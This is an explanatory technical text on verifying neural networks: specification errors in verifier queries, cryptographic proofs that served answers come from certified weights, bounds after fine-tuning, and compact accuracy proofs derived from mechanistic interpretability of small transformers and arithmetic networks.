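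Even a complete ONNX file can be ambiguous. The ONNX documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence with no formula, and it refers to other software for the details of several operations. Two programs might therefore treat the edges of an image differently, and a certificate based on one program's behavior would not be valid for the other.

Networks usually run on graphics processors, using small programs also called kernels. Some split a long sum across many parts of the chip and combine the partial results in an order that can vary between runs. The neuron that adds 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216 could output 0 on one run and 1 on another, with the same weights and input. TorchLean states what each kernel should compute, and under what conditions, but its users can only test whether the kernel does so.

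The specification can also go wrong when someone writes it down for a verifier. VNN-LIB, the usual query language, can only express a search for violations, so engineers have to negate each requirement. Suppose a network must always give the digit 7 the highest score. A violation is an input on which at least one of the other nine digits scores at least as high as 7. If an engineer writes "and" instead of "or", the verifier searches for an input on which all nine do so at once. It may correctly return UNSAT even if the network mistakes the 7 for a 1.

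Such an error is hard to spot because a robustness formula that fits on one line can take a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB. Cordeiro and colleagues describe two languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, that let engineers write the short formula and generate the query from it. The Imandra team hopes to extend its soundness theorem to Vehicle specifications, so that the proof would cover this translation too.

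### Tying a certificate to the weights that a company serves

Suppose a regulator has checked a certificate for a network, and the company then offers the network over the internet. Users see only the answers. The company could be running a smaller, cheaper network, or a version it has trained further, for which the certificate does not hold.

Cryptographic proofs of inference address this. The company publishes a *commitment* to the weights, a short fingerprint that in practice no other weights share. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the committed weights produced that answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents one such system, FlashProve. The engineer Tomer Solberg built another and, in *Sable* (2026), tests it on models with about 30 billion parameters.

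A proof needs an exact definition of the computation, but floating-point results vary with the order of additions. Solberg therefore replaces the model with one that uses only whole numbers and has a fixed rule for every rounding step. The company has to serve this whole-number model to its users. The prover records every intermediate value, about 600 billion numbers for a text of 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words), and encodes the values as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d in one variable agree at no more than d points, so if the prover changed a step, comparing the two sides of an equation at a random point, chosen from about 2<sup>124</sup>, would almost certainly expose it.

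For the model Qwen2.5-32B, a proof for 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and costs about 6.4 cents. Depending on the length and number of texts, proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. The proof is 135 megabytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. The whole-number model is also less accurate, and its most likely next token matches the original model's at 86.3% of positions.

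The checker has to get the commitment from a public registry or compute it from the weights, and must never accept it from the company's server. Sable suits only models with public weights, because each proof reveals some information about them. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct all the weights.

FlashProve hides the weights, and its designers have proved its protocol sound in Lean. Its C++ and GPU code has only been tested, so the trusted base still includes whichever one does the checking. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as a fast server takes to read the same text.

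Song objects that these proofs cover whole-number versions of models, while companies serve floating-point ones. FlashProve-Next instead checks a random sample of the floating-point steps and accepts small rounding differences, which weakens the guarantee. With the default settings, a company could replace almost half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit from a half to a tenth would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much work to produce the proof.

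The regulator would connect the two kinds of proof by publishing the certificate with the commitment to the weights it covers. Users could then confirm that an answer came from the certified weights. The certificate would have to describe the same arithmetic as the proof of inference. A certificate about Sable's whole-number model would have no floating-point gap, since every rounding step is part of the model's definition. But verifiers mostly reason about real numbers, and these models are far larger than any transformer in the verifiers' competition.

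A proof of inference doesn't show whether an answer is good. Suppose a company changes the weight 0.9 in the two-neuron network to 0.8 and publishes a commitment to the new weights. It can then prove that the network outputs 0.8 for a = 0 and b = 1. The proof is valid, but the answer differs from the true distance by 0.2, twice the error that the original certificate allows. Similarly, if a language model gives dangerous instructions, a valid proof can confirm that the model produced them.

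### Limits on how far fine-tuning has moved the weights

Companies often *fine-tune* a model, training it further for a particular purpose. This changes the weights and invalidates a certificate tied to the old ones. But if the changes are small, a limit on their size can sometimes preserve part of the old guarantee.

Suppose fine-tuning changes each of the six weights in the two-neuron network by at most 0.02. Since a and b are at most 1, the sum in each neuron changes by at most 0.04. ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, so h₁ and h₂ also change by at most 0.04. The new output weights are at most 1.02 and 0.92, so this changes y by at most 0.04 × 1.02 + 0.04 × 0.92 = 0.0776. The changes to the output weights add at most another 0.02, because the original h₁ + h₂ is at most 1. In total, y changes by less than 0.1. The original network was within 0.1 of |a − b|, so we know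 the new one is within 0.2 for every input without analyzing its weights again.

Even in this example, the guaranteed limit on the error has doubled. In a deeper network, the limit can become too large to be useful. If a change of 0.001 passes through 30 layers that can each double a difference, the limit at the output is more than a million, even though the true effect may be tiny.

When both sets of weights are public, anyone can measure the change by subtracting one from the other. If the weights are secret, a company could use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which establishes a claim without revealing the data behind it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes such proofs for language models. The auditor sees the model's design, a set of test texts, a commitment to the released weights and a claimed number, such as the average error on the texts, but not the weights themselves. To compare two versions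 of a model, the prover adds an earlier set of weights to the hidden data.

A similar proof could establish the largest change to any weight. That limit leads to a guarantee for every input, though often a very loose one, whereas a comparison on test texts gives an exact figure for those texts only.

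## Turning an explanation of a small transformer into a proof

Marabou's proofs come from a search through cases. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead worked out how a small transformer does its task, then used that explanation to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. Such a proof is *compact* if checking it takes much less computation than running the network on every input.

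Their transformers read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The task is simple enough to specify in one line. It has only 64<sup>4</sup>, or 16,777,216, possible inputs, so the researchers could compute each network's true accuracy and see how far the accuracy guaranteed by a proof fell below it. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, which is less than 2.5% of all possible inputs. Each network has 8,320 weights, and on average they answer 99.92% of all sequences correctly.

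### How the network finds the largest number

The network first turns each of the four numbers into a list of 32 values and adds another list that depends on the number's position. It then computes an *attention score* for each position. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 by dividing e<sup>s</sup> for each score s by the sum of these exponentials over all four positions. Each position contributes to each of the 64 possible answers, and the network averages these contributions using the weights. Finally, it adds a small contribution that depends only on the last number and outputs the answer with the highest total.

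Apart from softmax, these steps only add lists and multiply by matrices, so anyone can multiply the matrices together in advance. The result is three tables with 64 rows and 64 columns each:

- The attention table gives the score of each number, for each possible last number.
- The copying table gives what a number adds to each possible answer if it has all the weight.
- The direct table gives what the last number adds to each possible answer without passing through attention.

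Two smaller tables describe the effects of position.

Gross and colleagues studied these tables in one network and then confirmed the pattern in all 151 networks. The attention score rises by about 1.24 whenever a number increases by 1 and hardly depends on the last number in the sequence. Since e<sup>1.24</sup> is about 3.4, each number gets roughly 3.4 times the weight of a number one smaller. In the sequence 12, 60, 58, 5, the 60 gets about 92% of the weight and the 58 gets nearly all the rest. In the copying table, every number above about 6 adds most to the answer equal to itself.

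The explanation is that the network gives far more weight to larger numbers and copies the number with the most weight. Copying is unreliable for the smallest numbers, but this affects the answer only when all four numbers are small. All four are 6 or less in about one sequence in 7,000.

Researchers usually test such an explanation by *ablation*: they remove the parts of the network that should be unimportant if the explanation is right, then check whether the network still works. When Gross and colleagues set the effect of position on the attention scores to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. This supports the explanation, but a proof must also cover the part they removed, because the real network still contains it. In their proofs, they therefore use *pessimal ablation*, which assumes that each unexplained part takes the worst possible values within limits that the proof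 establishes. If the network's answer is right even with those values, it is also right with the actual ones.

### A program and an argument about the program

Write t for a sequence, M(t) for the network's answer, and f(t, M(t)) for a score that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each theorem has the form

average of f(t, M(t)) over all sequences t ≥ b.

The proof has two parts, C and Q. C is a program that reads the network's weights and returns a number. Q is a general argument that, for any weights in a network of this design, this number is never higher than the true average accuracy. Running C on a particular network's weights therefore gives a lower bound b on that network's average accuracy.

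Q doesn't mention particular weights, so the researchers had to prove it only once for each version of C. They could then run C on all 151 networks without studying each one again. If one of the networks had found the largest number in some other way, C would probably have returned a low number for it, but Q would still have been true.

C corresponds to the checker in the earlier cases, and Q to its soundness theorem, like the one Desmartin and colleagues proved in Imandra. The certificate is a record of C's run, which a regulator can reproduce by running C. Some versions of C also read hints from the producer, but the regulator does not need to trust these hints.

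The explanation mostly guides the design of C by determining which inputs the program groups together and which parts of the network it simplifies. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method using a program V(θ, E), which takes the weights θ and an explanation E and should return the tightest possible bound with the least computation.

The trusted base is large for such a small network. In a podcast interview with Filan (2025), *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross said that C is a function in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, and that the general arguments were done with pen and paper. Both could be moved to a proof assistant, but the team had not done so. For the shortest proofs, the paper only sketches the argument that C is sound. The arguments also concern real numbers, while C ran in floating-point arithmetic, and Gross and colleagues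 leave that gap to future work. A regulator would therefore have to trust PyTorch, the code of C, the rounding and several pages of mathematics that no machine has checked.

Q is short compared with even a list of the network's weights, so the researchers measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in C. This counts the work of checking a proof but leaves out the work of finding it, including any time people spent studying the network.

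### From every sequence to every triple

The simplest version of C runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences and counts the right answers. Q is then trivial, because the result is the accuracy by definition. This brute-force proof gives the exact average of 99.92% and takes about 2<sup>47</sup> operations, or 140 trillion, which a computer can do in a minute or so. But each additional number in the sequence multiplies the number of cases by 64. For sequences of 20 numbers, the same proof would need about 2<sup>148</sup> operations, roughly 2<sup>70</sup> times as many as it took to train GPT-3.

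A proof can also cover only some of the sequences. If the network is right on half of them, running it on that half proves an accuracy of at least 50%. This method requires no understanding of the network and provides a baseline in which the proven bound grows in proportion to the amount of computation.

The *cubic* proof beats this baseline by a wide margin. It runs a version of the network only on "pure" sequences, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other number, possibly repeated. For example, if the network is right for 20, 20, 50, 10 and for 35, 35, 50, 10, it must also be right for 20, 35, 50, 10.

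To see why, consider one wrong answer and its lead over the right answer, 50. The lead is an average, weighted by attention, of what each number contributes to it, and the wrong answer loses if its lead is negative. Suppose the 50 contributes −13 with a relative weight of 10, the 35 contributes 20 with a weight of 2, and the 20 contributes 8 with a weight of 1. (These values are invented, and the weight of the 10 is small enough to ignore.) The leads are:

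- for two 20s: (−130 + 8 + 8) / 12 = −114/12 = −9.5
- for two 35s: (−130 + 40 + 40) / 14 = −50/14 ≈ −3.6
- for one of each: (−130 + 8 + 40) / 13 = −82/13 ≈ −6.3

The top of the last fraction, −82, is halfway between −114 and −50, and the bottom, 13, is halfway between 12 and 14. A fraction formed like this always lies between the other two. So if the wrong answer loses in both pure sequences, it also loses in the mixed one. The direct contribution doesn't affect this argument, since all three sequences end in the same number. Position complicates it, so the program uses the least favourable order of the numbers and adds the most harmful effect position could have.

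The program then counts the sequences it has covered. When the largest number is 50 and the last is 10, there are 3 × 50<sup>2</sup> = 7,500 sequences with only one 50, because the 50 can be in any of three places and the two remaining numbers can each take 50 smaller values. Suppose the pure sequences pass the test for 45 of those 50 values. The network is right on 3 × 45<sup>2</sup> = 6,075 of the sequences. The program counts the other 1,425 as errors, although the network may be right on most of them.

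This proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3% across the 151 networks, using 2<sup>25</sup> (about 34 million) operations. The brute-force proof takes about four million times as many. With 2<sup>25</sup> operations, brute force could check only four sequences and would prove an accuracy of 0.00002%.

The cubic proof also works on longer sequences, because the number of triples doesn't grow with the length. Gross and colleagues trained further networks for sequences of 5, 10 and 20 numbers and proved average accuracies of at least 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%. Each proof took less than two minutes.

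This requires surprisingly little understanding of the network. Gross told Filan that the only insight needed is that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number. The proof treats everything else as error.

These theorems cover every possible input, unlike robustness proofs, but they allow some failures. An average accuracy of 95% may not help a regulator who worries about rare disasters. But the program calculates that average by finding which groups of sequences the model provably gets right, so the same run can also give some groups more weight or show where there is no guarantee.

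### Looking at only two numbers at a time

The computation needed for the cubic proof grows with the cube of the number of possible values. With 64 values this is little computation, but a language model may have a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which would make 125 trillion triples. Gross and colleagues therefore looked for *sub-cubic* proofs, in which the program never goes through all combinations of three numbers. These proofs use much more of the explanation.

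The exact value of a smaller number hardly matters if it is far enough below the largest. In the network studied most closely, when the largest number has all the weight, the right answer usually leads every other answer by at least 7 points. Before accounting for its weight, another number can typically reduce this lead by up to about 43 points. If that number is just below the largest, it has less than a third of the weight, so the possible reduction falls to about 13 points, which could still change the answer. At three below the largest, the possible reduction is about 1.1 points, and at four below it is about 0.3.

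For each combination of largest number, last number and count of smaller numbers, the producer supplies a *gap* and claims that the network is right whenever every smaller number is at least that far below the largest. The program tests this claim by combining the highest attention score that any permitted number could have with the greatest damage that any permitted number could do, even if these belong to different numbers. It can compute each of these worst cases from pairs of numbers.

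The table of gaps is untrusted evidence, like the evidence a certifying algorithm returns. Finding the gaps the simplest way takes longer than the brute-force proof, but the program only has to read and test them. The soundness theorem holds for any table of gaps, so a wrong entry can make the bound worse but never false. Most gaps are between 1 and 5. The program counts a sequence as an error if any of its numbers is below the largest by less than the gap, and this rule alone makes it count about 6.9% of all sequences as errors.

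### Averaging before taking the worst case

Combining separate worst cases can waste a great deal. Suppose a program needs the smallest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can't afford to try every combination of x, y and z. In this example, each variable has two values:

| | f for the two values of x | g for the two values of z |
|---|---|---|
| y = 1 | 10 or 12 | −9 or −8 |
| y = 2 | 0 or 4 | 1 or 3 |

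The smallest possible sum is 1, which occurs both at y = 1 (10 − 9) and at y = 2 (0 + 1). Adding the smallest f to the smallest g gives 0 − 9 = −9. This is a valid lower bound but a loose one, because it uses y = 2 for f and y = 1 for g.

The "mean+diff" trick splits f into its average over x and the deviation from that average. The averages are 11 for y = 1 and 2 for y = 2. Adding the smallest g for the same y gives 11 − 9 = 2 and 2 + 1 = 3, so the smaller sum is 2. The lowest deviation is −2, where f is 0 and its average is 2. The new limit is therefore 2 − 2 = 0, only 1 below the true value, and the program finds it without combining all three variables.

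The limit is valid for any f and g, but it is close only if f varies little with x. The explanation shows that the amount of attention on the largest number meets this condition because it depends very little on the last number in the sequence, so the program can average over the last number. This trick raises the sub-cubic proof's average bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
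|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2<sup>47</sup> | 99.92% | 2<sup>30</sup> |
| Cubic | 2<sup>25</sup> | 95.3% | 2<sup>14</sup> |
| Sub-cubic | 2<sup>21</sup> | 70.2% | 2<sup>13</sup> |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 2<sup>21</sup> | 34.9% | 2<sup>13</sup> |

For a network this small, a regulator would have no reason to prefer the sub-cubic proof. It saves some 30 million operations, a fraction of a second of computing time, and loses 25 percentage points. It is useful because it shows what happens when computation is limited, as it would be for a large network.

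### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to prove things about networks and gradually became a way to grade explanations. OpenAI used one GPT model to label the neurons of another, but it is hard to know how much to trust the labels. If an AI system supplied a proof instead, researchers could grade its understanding by the length of the proof and the tightness of the bound. An explanation that merely sounds convincing would not improve the grade. Later researchers have used compact proofs to choose between rival explanations of networks that do arithmetic.

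The measure concerns the work of running the network on every input, not the network's size. A description with more numbers than the network can still lead to a shorter proof if only a few of those numbers matter for each input.

To test whether shorter proofs need more understanding, Gross and colleagues counted the *unexplained dimensions* of each proof. These are the values someone would still have to look up to know the network's behaviour, assuming the structure used in the proof is right. The brute-force proof uses no structure, so it leaves 64 output scores unexplained for each of 64<sup>4</sup> sequences, or 2<sup>30</sup> values. The cubic proof leaves about 2<sup>14</sup> values, roughly the entries of the five tables. Across 102 versions of C, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained.

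This evidence is weaker than one might expect from 102 programs. Apart from the brute-force and cubic programs, all of them rest on the same explanation and combine one of ten ways to limit errors in the attention table, one of five ways to handle the direct table, and the choice of whether to use mean+diff. These combinations need similar amounts of computation and leave similar numbers of dimensions unexplained, so the trend depends mainly on the contrast between the brute-force program, the cubic program and the combinations as a group. Some correlation is also inevitable, because a program that has to look up more values needs more operations. Gross's stronger claim in the interview, that reasonably short proofs are impossible without understanding, is consistent with these results but goes well beyond them.

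The researchers also tested whether a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound when the amount of computation needed to check the proof stays the same. The explanation treats each entry in the attention table as a factor for its row times a factor for its column. A table with this structure is a matrix of *rank one*. Any table is a sum of rank-one tables, and its *singular values* measure how large each of them is. The largest singular value of the attention table averages about 7,800 and the next about 13, so the explanation is very nearly right. The ratio of the largest to the next varies between networks, and the bounds tend to be higher for networks with a larger ratio.

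For the version of C with the clearest trend, the ratio accounts for 41% of the variation in the bound (R<sup>2</sup> = 0.41). The effect is small, since a network with a ratio of 750 would have a bound less than three percentage points higher than one with the average ratio of 620. On longer sequences, the same version gave R<sup>2</sup> values between 0.22 and 0.42. Some link is also hard to avoid, because this program allows for an error proportional to whatever the rank-one table leaves out. The 151 networks share a design and training procedure, so they show how the bound responds to small differences in one explanation, rather than to a choice between a good explanation and a bad one.

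Across all versions, the trend reverses, and proofs that use more understanding give worse bounds. Gross and colleagues describe this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. The shortest proofs use the most understanding, but they also simplify the network most and so lose the most detail. A 70% bound from a short proof therefore can't be compared directly with a 95% bound from a longer one. It is fairer to compare proofs of similar length, such as those with and without mean+diff, which give bounds of 70.2% and 34.9%.

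Proofs can also reveal something about a network. For example, replacing every row of the direct table with the average row hardly changed the bound, so the last number must have little influence on the table's contribution. But the researchers acknowledge that their proofs led to no new kind of insight. They had already found the main explanation by ordinary methods.

### Small errors that add up

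The sub-cubic proof in the table still multiplies out all the matrices. A shorter proof, with a number of operations proportional to the number of weights, would have to skip this step. The attention table is the product of four matrices, so the program would have to establish that the product is close to rank one by examining the four separately.

Each of the four is also roughly simple. A program can split such a matrix into a rank-one part and a leftover, as in this small example:

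```
10.1   9.9       10  10        0.1  -0.1
 9.9  10.1   =   10  10   +   -0.1   0.1
```

When the program multiplies four such sums, it can exactly and efficiently compute every term that contains a rank-one part. The only remaining term is the product of the four leftovers.

Each entry in a product of two matrices is found by multiplying a row of the first by a column of the second, number by number, and adding the results. Suppose the row is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1). With the column (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1), the sum is 0.01 − 0.01 − 0.01 + 0.01 = 0. With the column (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1), it is 0.04. The numbers in both columns have size 0.1, so a program that measures only size has to allow for a sum of 0.04 in either case.

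The problem gets worse with longer rows and more matrices. If two 32-by-32 matrices have entries of size 0.1 with random signs, an entry of their product is typically about 0.06 but could be as large as 0.32. In a product of four such matrices, a typical entry is only about 0.02, while the largest possible entry is about 3.3. The actual errors mostly cancel, but the worst-case bound on them grows to more than 30 times the size of the original entries.

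Gross and colleagues measured this in their main network. The quantity that matters is how much the leftover term can change the difference between two attention scores in the same row:

| How the program limits the leftover term | Limit |
|---|---|
| Multiplies out all four leftovers (the true value) | 1.85 |
| Multiplies out some of them and combines the results using the sizes of their entries | 5.67 |
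| Uses the largest singular value of the full product | 10.7 |
| Multiplies the largest singular values of the four leftovers | 43 |
| Goes through the four one by one, with work in proportion to the number of weights | 97 |
| Multiplies their overall sizes (the root of the sum of all squared entries) | 2,732 |

On the same scale, increasing a number by 1 raises its score by about 7, so an error of 1.85 is harmless. But if the program has to allow for an error of 97, it can guarantee that the largest number gets the most weight only if that number is at least 14 above the others. Only about 40% of all sequences meet this condition, counting those in which the largest number appears more than once, and the network needs an even wider margin to answer reliably. When the program handled the attention table with this method, which takes the least computation, the average bound fell to 31.6%.

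When a version of C handled the direct table using only its singular values, the bound became vacuous. It guaranteed an average accuracy of only 0.00034%, or about 57 correct answers on the 16.8 million sequences, even though the networks are almost always right.

For the copying table, the researchers found no way to avoid multiplying out the matrices. They suspect that the proof needs this much computation because they don't understand how the network copies 64 different numbers using lists of only 32 values, which leaves a gap in their explanation.

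There may be nothing left to explain in the attention errors. The leftovers look like random noise, and Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, understandable reason why such noise fails to build up. Showing that numbers have no harmful pattern can be as much work as doing the whole calculation. One can't assume that the pattern is absent, either. When the researchers replaced the entries of the leftovers with random numbers of similar size, the limit fell from 1.85 to about 1.31. The real errors were about four standard deviations larger than chance would suggest, so the noise had some structure.

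Gross acknowledged to Filan that multiplying out a few matrices would be feasible even in a large language model. But most networks have nonlinear functions such as ReLU between their matrices, which prevent a program from multiplying the matrices together in advance. These transformers have no nonlinear functions apart from the softmax in their single layer. For most networks, a program would have to consider all the ways the errors might switch neurons on or off, which can take as much work as running the network on every input.

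Gross suggested training networks a little further to reduce the noise that a proof has to cover. A program could also multiply out only a random sample of the entries, with a small chance of error. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work, considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal and is developing average-case estimates instead.

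## Using proofs to judge rival explanations of arithmetic networks

In 2023 and 2024, two teams studied small networks trained on the same arithmetic task and described two different algorithms. Gross and colleagues' results cannot show whether proofs can settle such a disagreement, because nearly all the programs they compared are based on one explanation of one kind of network. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) proposes an account that combines the two algorithms and uses proofs to test it.

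The task comes from group theory. A *group* is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a member of the same set. One member must change nothing when combined with any other, each member must have a member that undoes it, and (ab)c must equal a(bc). For example, the six ways of shuffling three cards form a group. Suppose one shuffle swaps the cards in places 1 and 2, and another swaps those in places 2 and 3. Doing the first and then the second gives another shuffle, which moves the card in place 1 to place 3, the one in place 2 to place 1, and the one in place 3 to place 2. The order matters, because doing the second shuffle first moves the card in place 1 to place 2 instead.

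Wu and colleagues mainly used the 120 shuffles of five cards. A network receives one of the 14,400 possible pairs of shuffles and has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as the two combined. Each network has 128 ReLU neurons. A neuron adds a number that depends on one shuffle to a number that depends on the other and applies ReLU to the sum. The network then multiplies the result by a weight for each of the 120 answers and adds it to that answer's score.

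### Two accounts of the same neurons

Matrices can represent shuffles so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) found that each neuron's weights are combinations of the entries of one family of such matrices. They proposed that the network multiplies the matrices, but did not explain how ReLU neurons could do this.

Stander and colleagues (2024) noticed that a neuron treats all the shuffles in certain sets, called *cosets*, alike. One such set contains every shuffle that moves the card in place 2 to place 5. In their account, each neuron tests whether the combined shuffle belongs to a particular coset and, if it doesn't, favours the answers outside that coset. They did not specify how strongly a neuron responds in each case, which affects whether the network gives the right answer.

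The observations behind the two mechanisms are compatible, although *Evaluating Explanations* describes the mechanisms themselves as mutually inconsistent. Wu and colleagues proved that a single neuron's input weights have the structure they describe if and only if the weights fit both earlier descriptions. Their account adds an explanation of how the neurons work together.

In one version of their algorithm, scaled down to three cards, the network gives each place a fixed number, say 0, 1 and 3 for places 1, 2 and 3. It has nine neurons, one for each combination of a starting place and a final place. One of these neurons is for cards that start and end in place 2. The first shuffle moves the card from place 2 to some place q. To end in place 2, the card would have to be in some place p before the second shuffle. The neuron outputs max(0, number of p − number of q), and the network subtracts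 this from the score of every answer that leaves the card in place 2.

With the two swaps above, q is place 1 and p is place 3, so the neuron outputs 3 − 0 = 3, and the answer "leave all the cards where they are" loses 3 points. The right answer loses no points, because p and q are the same place for each of its cards.

Every wrong answer loses points. For its three cards, the places p are the places q in a different order, so the differences between their numbers add up to zero. These differences are not all zero, so at least one is positive. Working through the six answers shows that the right one leads by exactly 1, and the same is true for any other pair of shuffles.

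### From an explanation to a bound

Wu and colleagues turned both the coset account and their own into programs that compute a lower bound on accuracy. Each program does four things:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It computes a guaranteed lead for the right answer in the idealised network.
3. It computes a limit on how much the real network's scores can reduce that lead.
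4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than the limit.

If the idealised lead is 1 and the real scores can reduce it by at most 0.8, the real network must also give the right answer.

The producer supplies a label for each neuron, such as the starting and final places it deals with. In the experiments, an unreliable clustering program found the labels, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the labels that gave the best bound. This is safe because wrong labels, like wrong gaps in the sub-cubic proof, can only lower the bound.

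In the unified account, the right answer leads by the same margin for every pair, so the program needs to run the idealised network only once. The coset program has less information, so it averages each neuron's weights over the sets that the neuron should treat alike, then must assume the least favourable response that the coset account allows.

The researchers trained 100 networks, which answer nearly every pair correctly. Running a network on every pair took 2.20 seconds on average, while the program based on the unified account took 0.75 seconds. The difference should be greater for larger groups, because the work of running every pair grows with the cube of the group's size, while the program's work grows with the square.

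The unified account gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 of the networks and 0% for about half. The coset account gave 0% for all of them. It established a positive lead in the idealised networks, but the limit on how much the real networks could differ from them was always larger than this lead.

When Wu and colleagues examined the networks with poor bounds, they found that many worked differently. In some, the numbers assigned to the places varied from neuron to neuron, and others had no neurons for some combinations of places. These two faults affected 45 of the 100 networks. The other 55 had an average bound of 91.7%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall average of 50.4%. Testing the networks' answers would not have revealed the difference, since both kinds are almost always right.

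The account fits fewer of the networks trained on some other groups. It failed to fit 48 of 100 networks trained on shuffles of four cards and 78 of 100 trained on a group of 60 shuffles of five cards.

### What a bound of zero leaves open

Stander and colleagues had tested the coset account by changing parts of a network, and the results fitted it. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments on networks that add whole numbers and keep the remainder after division by 53. This group has no smaller groups inside it apart from the trivial one, because 53 is prime, so these networks cannot be using the coset algorithm. The results nevertheless pointed the same way:

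| Change to the network | Accuracy, shuffles of five cards | Accuracy, addition with 53 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of the weights for one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign for both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |

These experiments could have refuted the coset account, but passing them was weak evidence for it. A high bound from a proof, by contrast, is strong evidence for an explanation, because the program compares the real weights with the idealised ones and would return a low bound if they were far apart. A bound of zero is only weak evidence against an explanation, since the program's estimates may have been too loose. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions for the coset account may have been too severe, and that turning an informal explanation into a program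 is itself an informal step. They also wrote the programs for both explanations. A supporter of the coset account could still respond with a better program, which others could check without trusting its author.

### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

The explanation of how networks add with a remainder is also disputed. On a clock with 59 hours, for example, 40 + 30 = 11. A network trained on this task places the 59 numbers at different angles around a circle and averages the points for its two inputs. Points at 40° and 60° average to a point in the direction of 50°. The answer lies at the sum of the angles, 100°, so the neurons have to double the angle of the average. Earlier researchers ran all 3,481 pairs of numbers through the network and confirmed that the neurons do this, but that test does not explain how.

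Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that each neuron has an angle φ of its own. If the average points in direction s, the neuron's output is proportional to max(0, cos(s − φ)), and it pushes the answer towards the angle 2φ. Neurons near 50° respond most strongly and push towards 100°. The total score for an answer at angle t is roughly

sum over neurons of width × max(0, cos(s − φ)) × cos(t − 2φ),

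where the width comes from the neuron's weights. Each term is the area of a rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve. The exact area, an integral, is ⅔ cos(t − 2s), which is largest when t is twice s.

When s = 0 and t = 0, the exact area is about 0.667. With twelve neurons spaced 30° apart, the one at 0° has height 1, the two at ±30° have height 0.433, the two at ±60° have height −0.25, and the rest have height 0. The heights add up to 1.366, and each rectangle is π/6 (about 0.524) wide, so the total area is 0.715. With 24 neurons it is 0.678.

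This explanation leads to a proof because the curve's slope is never steeper than 2, whatever the inputs. The gap between a rectangle and the curve therefore has a limit that depends only on the rectangle's width and position. A program can add up these limits for the network's 512 neurons without running the network on any input. Running it on every pair of inputs would mean computing about 1.8 million neuron outputs.

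The limits are loose. For n equal rectangles they add up to 2π²/n, which is 0.82 for 24 rectangles. This is more than the whole area, although the actual error is only 0.012. For the trained network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the actual error was 3–5% of the typical area and the proved limit was 48–70%. Any limit below 100% is informative, since neurons that always output zero would have an error of 100%. One known reason for the gap is that a stretch where the rectangles are too wide often makes up for a neighbouring stretch where they are too narrow, but the researchers did not find a computationally efficient way to include this in the proof.

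The result also covers only part of the computation. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the limit concerns the |x|/2 term, for the angle each neuron mainly responds to. Yip and colleagues leave several smaller terms for later work, so they have no bound on the whole network's accuracy to compare with the 95% for card shuffles.

Those smaller terms mattered in a dispute over which algorithm such networks use. If two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, their average is close to the centre and gives only a weak signal. The "pizza" account predicts that the right answer will then have only a small lead, while the "clock" account predicts no such weakness. The network's design had led researchers to expect the pizza algorithm, but the clock formula fits its scores better (R² = 0.98, against 0.86). When Yip and colleagues isolated the |x|/2 half, the pizza formula fitted better (0.99, against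 0.85). They found that the neurons also respond weakly to a doubled angle, which strengthens the signal for exactly the pairs where the pizza algorithm is weak. They resolved the dispute by fitting formulas and inspecting weights, without using the bound.

### Easy to prove or true to the network

Judging explanations by bounds may favour those that are easy to turn into proofs over those that describe the network best. The coset account scored zero even though it contains true observations. For the networks that find the largest of four numbers, the mean+diff trick doubled a bound without changing the explanation, so the score depends partly on the skill of whoever writes the program.

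*Evaluating Explanations* treats a proof as a measure of some of the qualities a good explanation needs. It lists about a dozen such qualities, drawn from the philosophy of science, and calls them explanatory virtues. The tightness of the proof's bound measures accuracy, and the amount of computation needed to check the proof measures simplicity. A third virtue is being hard to vary, which means that any small change would make the explanation less accurate or add more complexity than the change is worth. A detail added only to improve the bound must therefore improve it enough to justify the extra length.

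The framework also explains why the bound alone is not enough to judge an explanation. The brute-force proof has a perfect bound, but it treats every input separately and predicts nothing new. Wu and colleagues' unified account predicts more. Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks use one family of four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size, but could not say why. In the unified account, the common family needs at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100.

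The reply overstates how much a useful bound depends on an explanation. According to *Evaluating Explanations*, whose co-author Louis Jaburi also worked on the card-shuffling study, a useful bound generally requires an explanation of the network's mechanism. But Marabou's proofs about aircraft controllers are far shorter than a test of every input, and they consist of thousands of cases that explain nothing. A fairer test, which neither of these studies ran, would compare an explanation's bound with the best one that an automatic search can prove with the same amount of checking.

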